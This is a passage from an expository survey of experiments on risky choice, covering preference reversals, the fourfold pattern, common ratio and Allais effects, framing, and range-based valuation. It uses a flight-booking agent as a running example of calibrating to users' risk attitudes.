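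A price is also random in this model. The chance that someone prices a lottery below $10 equals the chance that they would choose $10 over it. Two prices can therefore come out in the wrong order by accident. Collins and James fitted the model to each person's answers and compared its predictions with the reversals they observed, as a share of all pairs:

| Answers in | Direction of reversal | Observed | Predicted from noise |
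|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Usual (chose the P-bet) | 45% | 21% |
| Money | Opposite (chose the $-bet) | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | Usual (chose the P-bet) | 17% | 23% |
| Probability | Opposite (chose the $-bet) | 10% | 10% |

When people answer in money, the model predicts about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, but nearly all the observed reversals went the usual way. Its predictions are much closer to the observed reversals when people answer in probabilities. Collins and James conclude that reversals have two sources, the units of the answer and noise.

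The probability version changed more than the units. People also traded cash for a lottery instead of a lottery for cash, and they chose between lotteries made from their own answers. Collins and James doubt that the tailored lotteries explain the drop in reversals, because another of their treatments also used tailored lotteries and had more reversals than a matching treatment with fixed ones.

Within the probability task, people contradicted themselves more often than they did when naming prices. In the pricing task, such a contradiction would be pricing a 25% chance of $40 above a 33% chance of $40. Two formats may agree because they share a bias, so a developer can't pick the better one just by counting reversals.

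Collins and James also estimated each person's risk aversion and noise (how erratically they answered) separately for each format. The noise estimates were correlated across formats, but the risk aversion estimates were not, so someone who looked cautious in one format was no more likely than anyone else to look cautious in another. This makes it hard to set an agent's caution for an individual user from a single format.

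### The fourfold pattern

In all these experiments people compare two risky bets. Choosing and pricing also give different results for a single bet, which affects one of the best-known findings about risk, the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested were risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses.

Prospect theory explains the pattern through its probability weights. If a 10% chance counts for more than 10%, a small chance of a prize looks attractive and a small chance of a loss looks frightening. If an 80% chance counts for less than 80%, both effects reverse. The weights must be strong enough to overcome the curve of the value function, which favours caution for gains and risk-taking for losses.

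Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, tested whether the pattern would hold when the format changed. They gave 96 students at the University of New Mexico six lotteries, with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20. Each student sat alone with an experimenter, who counted out $22 in dollar bills, enough to cover any loss, and showed the odds on a spinner like those in board games.

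In the choice task, students chose between a lottery and its expected value for certain, such as an 80% chance of $20 or a sure $16. In the pricing task, they wrote down the most they would pay to play a lottery over gains, or to avoid one over losses, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules. 64 students did the choice task first and 32 did the pricing task first, without knowing that another task would follow. The table compares answers from each group's first task and omits the 40% lotteries, because prospect theory predicts roughly neutral risk attitudes there.

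| Lottery | Expected value | Average price | Predicted attitude | Share with that attitude, pricing | Share with that attitude, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 | Seeking | 47% | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 | Averse | 88% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | $5.70 to avoid | Averse | 69% | 31% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | $12.60 to avoid | Seeking | 81% | 41% |

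The fourfold pattern appeared in the pricing task but not in the choice task. Of the 32 students who priced first, 10 showed all four attitudes. Of the 64 who chose first, only 4 did, the number expected if they had chosen by coin toss, and 7 showed the opposite of all four. The pricing result was weakest for the unlikely gain, where the median price of $2 equaled the expected value.

Suppose a cheap ticket carries a 10% chance of a $20 rebooking fee. A developer who relied on the average price would tell the agent to pay up to $5.70 to remove the risk, but one who relied on the choices would conclude that most users wouldn't pay even $2.

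The prices suggest that an 80% chance of $20 was worth only about $12 to people. If so, a sure $16 should have been an easy choice, yet 56% of students took the lottery. The lack of a pattern in the choices therefore can't be due to the two options being close in value.

Harbaugh and colleagues also let the students review and change their answers, first after each task and again with all twelve answers in front of them. Of the 96 students, 77 changed at least one answer, but the results of both tasks stayed much the same. The results were also similar for students who did the tasks in the opposite order.

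Fear of a loss might still have lowered the prices, because someone who pays to play a lottery over gains can end up with less than the original $22, which can't happen in a choice between a lottery and a sure gain. Harbaugh and colleagues therefore ran a new choice task in which 32 more students decided whether to give up the lottery's expected value in exchange for playing it, or said that they didn't care. None of the 32 showed the full fourfold pattern, and the most common combination, with five students, was its exact opposite. When these students then priced the lotteries, the fourfold pattern appeared again. In 42% of the cases where a final price showed risk aversion or risk seeking, the same student's choice showed the opposite.

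### Is pricing just harder?

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that pricing imposes a heavier cognitive load than choosing. They draw on "dual-self" models, in which a deliberate self restrains an impulsive one and loses some control when the mind is busy. They also cite an experiment by Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro in which people under cognitive load became more averse to small risks and more impatient.

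Their own results give this explanation only limited support. They did not vary the load while keeping the format fixed, so the load is one of several differences between the tasks. More aversion to small risks would explain the low price for the likely gain, but the same students were risk seeking about the likely loss. The pattern also remained even though the students had at least 30 seconds for each answer, practice with the payment rules and two chances to revise. It doesn't require the complex Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, because Tversky and Kahneman found it without using them.

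Harbaugh and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that people who don't know how to price a lottery use a rule of thumb. They might start halfway between the best and worst outcomes and move some way towards the likelier one. For a 10% chance of winning $20, they would start at $10 and come down to perhaps $5, which looks like risk seeking. Paying the same $5 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20 looks like risk aversion. A person could therefore show the fourfold pattern without having any particular attitude to risk.

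The average prices for the three lotteries over gains were $4.90, $8.10 and $12.20, close to $4 plus half the expected value. The prices for avoiding losses were similar, at $5.70, $9.60 and $12.60. The students priced the likely gain well below its expected value, which overpricing of the kind Lichtenstein and Slovic described would not produce by itself.

The limits on the random price could add to the effect. Someone with a lottery worth $2 can err far upwards but only $2 downwards, so careless answers raise the average. At the other end of the range, there is more room to err downwards. If these errors were the whole explanation, the median price should stay close to the expected value. It did for the unlikely gain, but it moved to $12 for the likely gain and to $4.50 and $13 for the two losses.

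A better test of the load explanation would be to have people remember a string of digits while they choose. If load produces the fourfold pattern, their choices should then show it. It is also unclear how far the choice results generalise. In Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland's single choice, 77% took a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4, which is worth $3.20 on average. Harbaugh's students faced the same odds, but the sure sum equalled the gamble's average payoff, and only 44% took it. Either the setting or the stakes made a large difference, so the New Mexico choices don't prove that people are neutral about risk whenever nobody asks them for a price.

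## The certainty effect in choices and in valuations

Freeman's question about a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4 is a small-stakes copy of the most famous question in research on risk. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine amounts of 3,000 and 4,000, and then asked again with both chances cut to a quarter:

- A: 3,000 for sure, or B: an 80% chance of 4,000
- C: a 25% chance of 3,000, or D: a 20% chance of 4,000

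As Echenique and Tserenjigmid recount, 80% took A over B, but only 35% took C over D.

With u(0) = 0, someone who prefers A to B must have u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000), and someone who prefers D to C must have 0.2 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000). Dividing the second inequality by 0.25 gives 0.8 · u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both choices. The two choices also violate the independence axiom, because C is a 25% chance of getting A and D is a 25% chance of getting B, with nothing otherwise. Choosing A and D is the common ratio effect, and choosing B and C is the reverse effect. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first such problem in 1953.

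Prospect theory attributes the switch to the certainty effect. With the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, lowering a prize's probability from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight by only 10%.

In the flight example, users who care about certainty for its own sake might want the agent to buy today when the booking site is reliable and wait for the sale when the site usually fails. If the switch from buying to waiting is only noise, the agent should follow the same plan in both cases.

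### How much noise can explain

Let Δ be the utility gap between A and B:

Δ = u(3,000) − 0.8 · u(4,000).

The gap between C and D is 0.25 · u(3,000) − 0.2 · u(4,000), or 0.25Δ. In general, multiplying all the winning probabilities by r multiplies the gap by r. If noise enters through the function F, as in the logistic model, then

P(A over B) = F(Δ) and P(C over D) = F(rΔ).

F(0) is 1/2, so a smaller r moves the choices closer to an even split. The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that experimenters could mistake this shift for a violation of expected utility. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues go further, arguing that we can learn little about people's preferences from the existing choice data without strong assumptions about noise.

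Suppose everyone has the same utility function and the noise is logistic. If 80% choose A over B, then kΔ is ln 4, or about 1.39. For C and D it is a quarter of that, about 0.35, so 59% choose C. If errors are independent, 33% will choose A and D, and only 12% will choose B and C. The violations are lopsided even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. If most people chose B instead, the same noise would produce the reverse pattern.

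Noise explains a fall from 80% to 59%, but not a fall to 35%, because it can't push the majority to the other side when everyone has the same preference.

The share choosing C could fall further in a mixed population. In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, McGranaghan and colleagues (2022) work out how far, assuming that everyone satisfies expected utility and chooses their preferred option at least half the time. The table applies their formulas to Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and adds the logistic cases.

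| Assumption | Share choosing C when 80% choose A |
|---|---|
| One shared utility, logistic noise | 59% |
| Different utilities and noise levels, logistic noise | at least 56% |
| Any noise, if scaled-down choices are noisier for everyone | at least 40% |
| Any noise | at least 30% |
| Kahneman and Tversky's respondents | 35% |

Logistic noise barely closes the gap, even in the most favourable mixture, where about 88% of people choose A nine times out of ten and the rest never do. Reaching 40% would require 80% of people to prefer A and C, always choose A, but choose C over D only half the time, while the other 20% never make a mistake.

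The figure can reach 30% only if 60% of people prefer A and C and toss a coin only in the second question, while the other 40% prefer B and D and toss a coin only in the first. It is hard to see why noise would affect the two groups in opposite ways. Noise therefore seems a poor explanation for a drop as large as Kahneman and Tversky's, although the five points between 35% and 40% could be sampling error. It is a much better explanation for the many smaller drops other experimenters have found.

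### Asking for values instead

McGranaghan and colleagues' solution is to replace each choice with a valuation. A person answers two questions:

- What sure sum is exactly as good as an 80% chance of 4,000?
- What sum, at a 25% chance, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 4,000?

Under expected utility, the two answers are equal because the factor of a quarter cancels out. Someone who especially values certainty gives a lower answer to the first question, because they will accept a smaller sum if it is certain.

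Suppose a person values the 80% chance at 2,700, but their first answer is equally likely to be 50 too high or too low, and their second is equally likely to be 400 too high or too low. If the same errors affect their choices, they will always take a sure 3,000, because 2,650 and 2,750 are both below it. But they will take the 25% chance of 3,000 only half the time, because the second valuation is 3,100 the other half. Their choices show a common ratio effect, even though both valuations average 2,700 and each is the higher one half the time.

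This suggests two tests. A mean test compares the average answers to the two questions, and a sign test checks whether the second answer is higher than the first in half of the cases where they differ.

McGranaghan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic preference for certainty. Individuals varied a great deal, but their departures from expected utility had no consistent direction overall. The same participants also made paired choices, which showed how noise could produce a common ratio effect even in people whose valuations revealed no matching preference.

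### Noise in the valuations

Valuations are noisy too, and the mean test can give the wrong result when utility is curved. To someone with square-root utility, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,560. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 5 units of utility. Utility is squared to convert it back into money, which raises the high answers more than it lowers the low ones, so the first valuation averages 2,585. In the second question, all the utilities are a quarter as large, so the same noise is four times as large relative to them, and the average rises to 2,960.

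Noise alone produces the difference of 375, even though it looks like a taste for certainty. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that, with this kind of noise and a utility curve that bends the usual way, the mean test is biased towards finding the effect. This bias therefore can't explain why they found no effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that if noise can differ freely between the two questions, a person who satisfies expected utility can, for a suitable degree of risk aversion, produce any pair of average valuations. In their example, the true value of an 80% chance of $30 to someone with square-root utility is $19.20, but noise can raise the average answer to almost $38.40.

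The average gets that high only if the person answers close to zero half the time and close to $77 the other half, for a lottery that pays at most $30. If nobody answers above $30 and errors in utility remain symmetric, this person's average answer can't exceed $20.40. The theorem is correct, but for someone with moderate risk aversion the realistic bias is much smaller than "anything goes" suggests.

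Curvature doesn't affect the sign test, which uses only the order of the two answers. But the test does depend on how the errors in those answers are related. Suppose the correct answers are equal, and each answer given is equally likely to be $1 too low, correct or $1 too high. If a low first answer always comes with a correct second one, a correct first with a high second, and a high first with a low second, the second answer is higher two times out of three. Errors seem unlikely to be linked this way, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test can also fail when errors are independent.

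The layout of a price list is a more ordinary source of bias. *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion* (Vieider, 2016) examined a 2014 experiment in Afghanistan in which Callen and colleagues seemed to find a strong preference for certainty. Participants used one list to report what chance of 450 was as good to them as a sure 150, and another to report what chance of 450 was as good as an even chance of 450 or 150. If u(450) = 1 and u(0) = 0, each answer implies a utility for 150, and the two utilities should be equal under expected utility. The utility was 0.62 from the list with the sure sum and 0.26 from the other.

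Vieider pointed out that people who switch at a random row would produce the same pattern. On average they would switch at a 55% chance in both lists, giving utilities of 0.55 and 0.10. To separate the two explanations, he added a third list to find what chance of 450 people considered as good as an even chance of 150 or nothing. No option in this list is certain, so a taste for certainty predicts a low utility, like the one from the second list, while random switching predicts a high one. He ran all three lists for real money with 865 villagers in Karnataka, India.

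| Fixed option | Utility of 150 implied by the answers |
|---|---|
| 150 for sure | 0.53 |
| 450 or 150, even chance | 0.33 |
| 150 or nothing, even chance | 0.71 |

The third list gave the highest utility. It halves the first list's chance of getting 150, so the two form a common ratio test, and they show a reverse common ratio effect. Noise in a list can evidently create a taste for certainty or its opposite, depending on where the risk-neutral row falls. Vieider also found that people were less cautious when the sure sum varied from row to row than when the probability did. He suggests that a fixed sure sum becomes a reference point, so that winning nothing feels like a loss.

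### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep the choices and change the test. They call the usual comparison the weak paired choice test, because it rejects expected utility whenever the shares choosing A and C differ. Their strong paired choice test rejects it only when the majority changes sides:

P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 if and only if P(C over D) ≥ 1/2.

Noise that only shrinks a majority towards 50% doesn't trigger the strong test, but Kahneman and Tversky's results do, because 80% and 35% are on opposite sides of 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the test remains unbiased under a wide range of noise models, including the logistic one.

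They also defend the weak test for anyone who accepts random expected utility, where the noise is in the utility function itself. Scaling the probabilities then scales the random part of utility along with the rest, so choice shares should stay the same. They object that added noise breaks the independence axiom from the start. In one example, a person whose choices include added noise never takes a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, but takes a 25% chance of $10 over a 22.5% chance of $30 about 21% of the time.

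An economist may see this as a defect in the model, but a psychologist might reply that people do make more mistakes when options are close.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to 143 earlier experiments and to the choices from the 2024 experiment:

| Data | Common ratio effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|
| 143 earlier experiments | 41% | 7% |
| McGranaghan and colleagues | 10% | 10% |

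The results of the earlier experiments go mostly in one direction, which chance would not produce. The 2024 choices show no tendency in either direction, consistent with the valuations from the same people.

The strong test assumes that if most people choose an option, most people prefer it. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer A to B and C to D. They always choose A, but they make so many mistakes between C and D that they choose each half the time. The other third prefer B and D and always choose them. Two-thirds of the group will then choose A and only one-third will choose C, so the strong test rejects expected utility even though everyone's preferences satisfy it.

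Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that allowing for such populations makes expected utility almost impossible to reject. They simulated choices by a person with prospect theory preferences, who preferred a sure $12 to a 50% chance of $30 but preferred a 10% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $12. The strong test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations, while the more permissive standard, which allows any mixture of people and any noise, rejected it in 3.

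Both points are right. The permissive standard is better for avoiding a false report of a violation, and the strong test is better for detecting a real one. Repeated answers from the same people would help, because we would not have to infer a preference from a vote.

### Using response times

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues collected such answers from 115 students in Zurich. The students made each choice 11 times, with at least two other choices between repetitions, and were paid for one of their 198 choices. In a typical problem, they chose between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21 francs, and later between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21 francs. Every student contradicted themselves at least once.

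Choosing the sure sum seven times out of 11 doesn't prove that someone prefers it. If noise is lopsided, it may make the sure sum look slightly better on many occasions and the gamble look much better on a few. People decide faster when one option looks much better, so in this case they would choose the gamble quickly and the sure sum slowly.

The method, which comes from *Time will tell*, uses this regularity. Let p(x) be the share of times a person chooses x over y, and F_x(t) the fraction of those choices that took no longer than t. The data reveal a preference for x if

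p(x) · F_x(t) ≥ p(y) · F_y(t) for every t.

In other words, whatever time limit we pick, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y within it. If so, every model in a broad class that fits both the choices and the times gives x the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. Otherwise, we can't conclude anything.

The condition held in 89% of cases. The table shows how many of the students with a clear preference in both halves of a problem then preferred the riskier option. The last three rows cover the common consequence effect, a related violation in which the experimenter removes a prize that both options share.

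| Problem | Preferred the riskier option when the other was certain | Preferred it when neither was certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio I | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio II | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio III | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence IV | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence V | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence VI | 34% | 53% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the common ratio effect is a genuine preference. They accept that earlier choice data couldn't settle whether it is, and note that finding no effect in valuations doesn't show there is none. The sign test also requires noise in valuations to be symmetric, which they doubt because prices and choices often disagree in experiments on preference reversals.

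The theorem applies to a person's true response times, which 11 answers can only roughly estimate. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would satisfy the condition, checked with a simple running count, about 45% of the time. A student with no clear preference between the scaled-down gambles could therefore appear to have one, and about half of such students would seem to prefer the riskier gamble. This could explain much of the rise in common ratio problem III, but it less easily explains the 61% and 65% in the other two problems. The condition also held in 86% of the scaled-down pairs, far more often than it would with coin tosses.

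It held in 93% of the pairs with a sure option. The difference suggests that scaled-down choices are noisier, which models with added noise predict and random expected utility does not. The Zurich data partly support both sides. Noise does seem to grow when the chances shrink, but a preference reversal remains after allowing for that noise.

### Where experimenters look

All three common ratio problems in Zurich produced the effect, while the 2024 choices produced as many reversals one way as the other. Part of the reason may be the choice of prizes and probabilities. The 143 earlier experiments come from Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, who reanalysed 14,909 pairs of choices from 39 articles. They compared the number of people who chose A and D with the number who chose B and C, which is a form of the weak test. By this measure, 85 experiments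 (59%) showed the common ratio effect, 43 showed no effect and 15 showed the reverse. Several features of the design made a difference:

- Each reduction of 0.1 in the common ratio raised the probability of choosing A and D by about 5 percentage points.
- People chose A and D more often when the middle prize was close to the highest one.
- Large imaginary prizes made the pattern more common, while large real prizes made it less common.
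- Showing each gamble as a simple list of chances, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raised the probability by about 21 points.

Both noise and prospect theory predict the influence of the common ratio, so it doesn't help to separate them. The influence of real money fits noise somewhat better, if people take more care when more is at stake. The last feature, whether risk is described in stages or as one number, matters for anyone who describes an agent's plans to users. Someone may prefer to buy today if told "The site will probably fail, but if it works you save $10", but prefer to wait if told "you have a 20% chance of saving $10".

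Experimenters have also mostly used sure sums between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff. Kahneman and Tversky's sure 3,000, for example, is 94% of their gamble's average of 3,200. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that this is sensible, because an experiment with one set of prizes can detect the effect only in people who are close to indifferent. They tested a prospect theory preference on 3,645 combinations of probabilities and prizes up to $10. Only 383 (10.5%) produced a switch from A to D, and in all of those the sure sum was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's average.

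The 10% rate of the standard certainty effect in the 2024 choices is therefore about what we would expect even if people followed prospect theory. But the reverse effect also occurred at a rate of 10%, and none of the simulated combinations produced it.

Valuations avoid the need to find the right sum, because each person supplies their own. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, used them to map a much wider range of probabilities. They also linked the common ratio problem to Allais's better-known problem. In that problem, people first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing gives a second choice, between an 11% chance of $1 million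 and a 10% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility this change can't alter anyone's preference, but people often take the sure $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

This is the common consequence effect, or Allais paradox. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) call it fragile in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. Of the 81 experiments they reanalysed, 38 showed the effect and 16 showed the reverse.

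Five lotteries are enough to study both problems together:

- A: $27 for sure
- B: a 90% chance of $35
- B′: a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35
- C: a 10% chance of $27
- D: a 9% chance of $35

A common ratio test compares the choice between A and B with the choice between C and D. A common consequence test does the same but replaces B with B′, a mixture that gives a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer A to B′.

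McGranaghan and colleagues gave versions of these problems to 2,102 people online, using 20 combinations of the chance of the higher prize in B and the common ratio. Valuations showed both effects when the chance was high and the ratio was small, close to their classic values. The common ratio effect weakened as the ratio rose and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The common consequence effect became a substantial reverse effect when the chance of the higher prize was low. Average choices followed the same pattern.

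The team that found no systematic preference for certainty in 2024 later found a common ratio preference with the same kind of question, in the region that most earlier experimenters had tested. The claim that noise explains all of the classic effect now looks too strong, and so does the claim that the effect holds everywhere, which the standard versions of prospect theory imply.

The results also cast doubt on whether certainty has a special appeal. If it did, people should have been less willing to give up the sure $27 for a mixture like B′ than to choose D over C, because taking B′ also means giving up certainty. Across much of the range, they were more willing. McGranaghan and colleagues propose instead that people weigh their overall chance of winning something against the average size of the winnings. B′ would then be attractive because it adds a chance of a larger prize while leaving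 only a 1% chance of nothing. They devised this model after seeing the data, and the most common combination of preferences described only 15% of individual cases, so the model needs a new test.

The flight example lies outside the usual range, because the sure $10 is only 67% of the gamble's average of $15. If most users prefer to wait even when the saving is certain, asking them again with smaller chances can't reveal a switch from the sure saving to the gamble, however much they value certainty. The developer would learn more by first asking users what sure saving they would find as good as the sale, and then what saving would make a 20% chance of getting it as good as a 10% chance of $30.

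## How wording and surrounding options change the value of a gamble

The wording of the outcomes, and any list of amounts to pick from, can change the answer to a question about matching sums. For example, a user's possible fares can be described as savings or as extra costs. Compared with the full fare, buying today saves $10 for certain, and waiting has an even chance of saving $30 or nothing. Compared with the sale price, buying today costs an extra $20 for certain, and waiting has an even chance of costing an extra $30 or nothing. The fares are the same in both descriptions.

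### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 72% |
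| Losses | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will | 22% |

Prospect theory explains the switch by a change in reference point. People who start from 600 deaths see the programmes as gains, and people who start from no deaths see them as losses. With the median parameters from 1992, which came from gambles over money, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and the gamble about 94. In the other version, the certain deaths are worth −195 and the gamble −157, before multiplying both by λ. The same person can therefore prefer the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

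The flight question can produce the same switch. Suppose someone values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size. They buy today if the question is about savings (3.16 for buying, 2.74 for waiting) but wait if it is about extra costs (−4.47 for buying, −2.74 for waiting).

The effect replicates well, though at about half its original size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people. The difference between the wordings was significant in 86% of the samples. It averaged 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original, or a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. It varied no more between samples than chance would produce, and was similar online and in laboratories, and inside and outside the United States.

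One failure came from an unusually realistic problem. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about rules for reopening their state, with 600 deaths a week at stake. Answers differed by only about 5 points between wordings, which was not significant. Two other findings in the paper give reason to doubt that framing fades when people take a decision seriously. Most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from 2020 were at least as large as the estimate from the 36 samples. Among his own respondents, those who knew somebody who had died of COVID showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, although there were too few of them to rule out chance.

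### The missing half of the sure option

The two versions are equivalent only if people infer the outcome that the sure option leaves out. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it makes sense for people to switch.

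Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". The gap shrank from 32 points (58% against 26%) to 16 (59% against 43%), but with about 38 people per version, the reduction could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, repeated the test with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. In the two most recent classes where their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly", with 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die.

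In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number and found the usual effect only among those who had read it as "at least". But people answered this question after choosing, so they could have picked the reading that justified their choice, which weakens the evidence.

A broader version of the objection has held up better. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people. Some descriptions gave only the good outcomes, some only the bad and some both. The framing effect could grow, vanish or reverse depending on which descriptions were paired. DeKay and Dou point out that prospect theory cannot explain this, since leaving out the 400 deaths does not change anyone's outcome. Two rival theories explain the results better. In the explicated valence account,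 people respond to whether the stated outcomes are good or bad. In fuzzy-trace theory, they reduce the options to a gist, such as "some people live" against "maybe nobody does".

Yet some of the effect remained when the descriptions matched. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) confirmed this in a larger replication with 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between fully described options. Stating both halves of every outcome is therefore an easy precaution for a developer, but it won't entirely remove the influence of wording on the answers.

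### Splitting a decision into parts

In the 1981 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman also varied how a problem was divided up. They gave three groups the choices below and played out the choice of one in ten participants for real money.

| Choice | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|
| $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| The same choice, after a first stage that 75% of players fail | 74% |
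| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

Players in the second group had to choose before the first stage, so they faced the same chances as the third group. But they answered like the first group, as if the $30 were certain. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect.

Some such answers are hard to defend as a matter of taste. In another problem, 150 people made two choices together. Of these, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better pair. An agent that applied people's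 answers one by one would choose the worse pair for them.

### Ranks, ranges and totals

Gain-loss wording changes what people compare an outcome with. Other amounts can do this even if the wording stays the same, and economists and psychologists have proposed several formulas for how. In decision by sampling, which Stewart (2009), in *Decision by sampling*, sets out, people have no internal scale of value. They compare an amount with others that they remember or can see, and count how often it wins:

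value of x = (number of sampled amounts below x) / (number of sampled amounts).

The amount 20 has a value of 0.75 when it is compared with 5, 10, 15 and 40, because it is larger than three of the four. Its value falls to 0.25 when it is compared with 15, 30, 40 and 50, because it is larger than only one.

The past savings a user remembers can reverse a choice between gambles. Suppose a user accepts the probabilities in the flight question as stated and remembers savings of $2, $5, $8, $12 and $40. The sure $10 is more than three of the five, so its value is 0.6. The $30 is more than four, so an even chance of it has a value of 0.4, and the user buys today. If the remembered savings were $5, $15, $20, $25 and $50, the $10 would be more than only one of them. Its value would fall to 0.2 while the gamble's stayed at 0.4, so the user would wait.

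Stewart uses the same idea to derive the curves of prospect theory from the amounts and risks that people encounter in daily life. Small sums are more common than large ones, so going from $10 to $20 passes many more remembered amounts than going from $1,010 to $1,020. The value curve therefore flattens as amounts grow, even if no one has a curved utility function.

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, combines rank with distance. If the amounts in view, in ascending order, are x₁ to xₙ, the value of the i-th is

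S(xᵢ) = c · (i − 1)/(n − 1) + (1 − c) · (xᵢ − x₁)/(xₙ − x₁),

where c is the weight on rank. Normalisation models instead divide each value by the size of what is on offer. In the simplest version,

N(x) = x / (σ + T),

where T is the total of all the values in view, including x, and σ is a constant that keeps the result finite. Range normalisation puts the gap between the highest and lowest values in place of T. Here is how each rule treats the amount 20 if σ is zero:

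| Rule | With 5, 10, 15 and 40 | With 15, 30, 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Position within the range | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Divided by the total | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Divided by the range | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Dividing every option's value by the same number preserves their order but shrinks the gaps between them, and in the logistic model of response noise, smaller gaps mean more mistakes. Suppose two gambles are worth 20 and 15, and each value is divided by the sum of all the values in view. The gap between the two is 0.125 if a third gamble is worth 5, and 0.067 if the third is worth 40. If k is 10, people who pick one of the first two will pick the better one 78% of the time when the third is worth 5 and 66% of the time when it is worth 40. Valuing options by rank can also change how much extra risk a larger prize is worth, because it widens some gaps and narrows others.

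### Prospect relativity

*Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) borrowed its method from research on hearing. When people judge which tones are half as loud as a reference tone, their answers depend almost entirely on the range of tones they hear. The study tested whether the value people place on a gamble depends as much on the other options they are shown.

In one experiment, 14 students put their own price on 20 gambles, such as a 60% chance of £400. Another 16 students picked the nearest value from four options, which were either all below the first group's average or all above it. If each person had a fixed value in mind, those given the low options would often pick the highest, and those given the high options would often pick the lowest. At least one of those two options would get half the answers or more, whatever the spread of values. Both options got significantly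 less than half, and the low-option and high-option groups distributed their answers over the four positions in much the same way.

The result held under several changes to the experiment. It was smaller when the same person saw both low and high lists. In a test with 60 professionals at a conference, one group could answer only between 10% and 40% of a gamble's average payoff, and another only between 60% and 90%. The average position chosen within the available range did not differ detectably between the two groups.

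People may reasonably assume that an experimenter offers sensible amounts, and take the list as a hint. To give them a reason to ignore it, Stewart and colleagues adapted the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Participants picked a way to split a sum into a sure amount and a prize to gamble for, and a second person would take the better part, so the best strategy was to make the two parts equally good. The lists still affected participants' choices, although only 19 people took part in this version.

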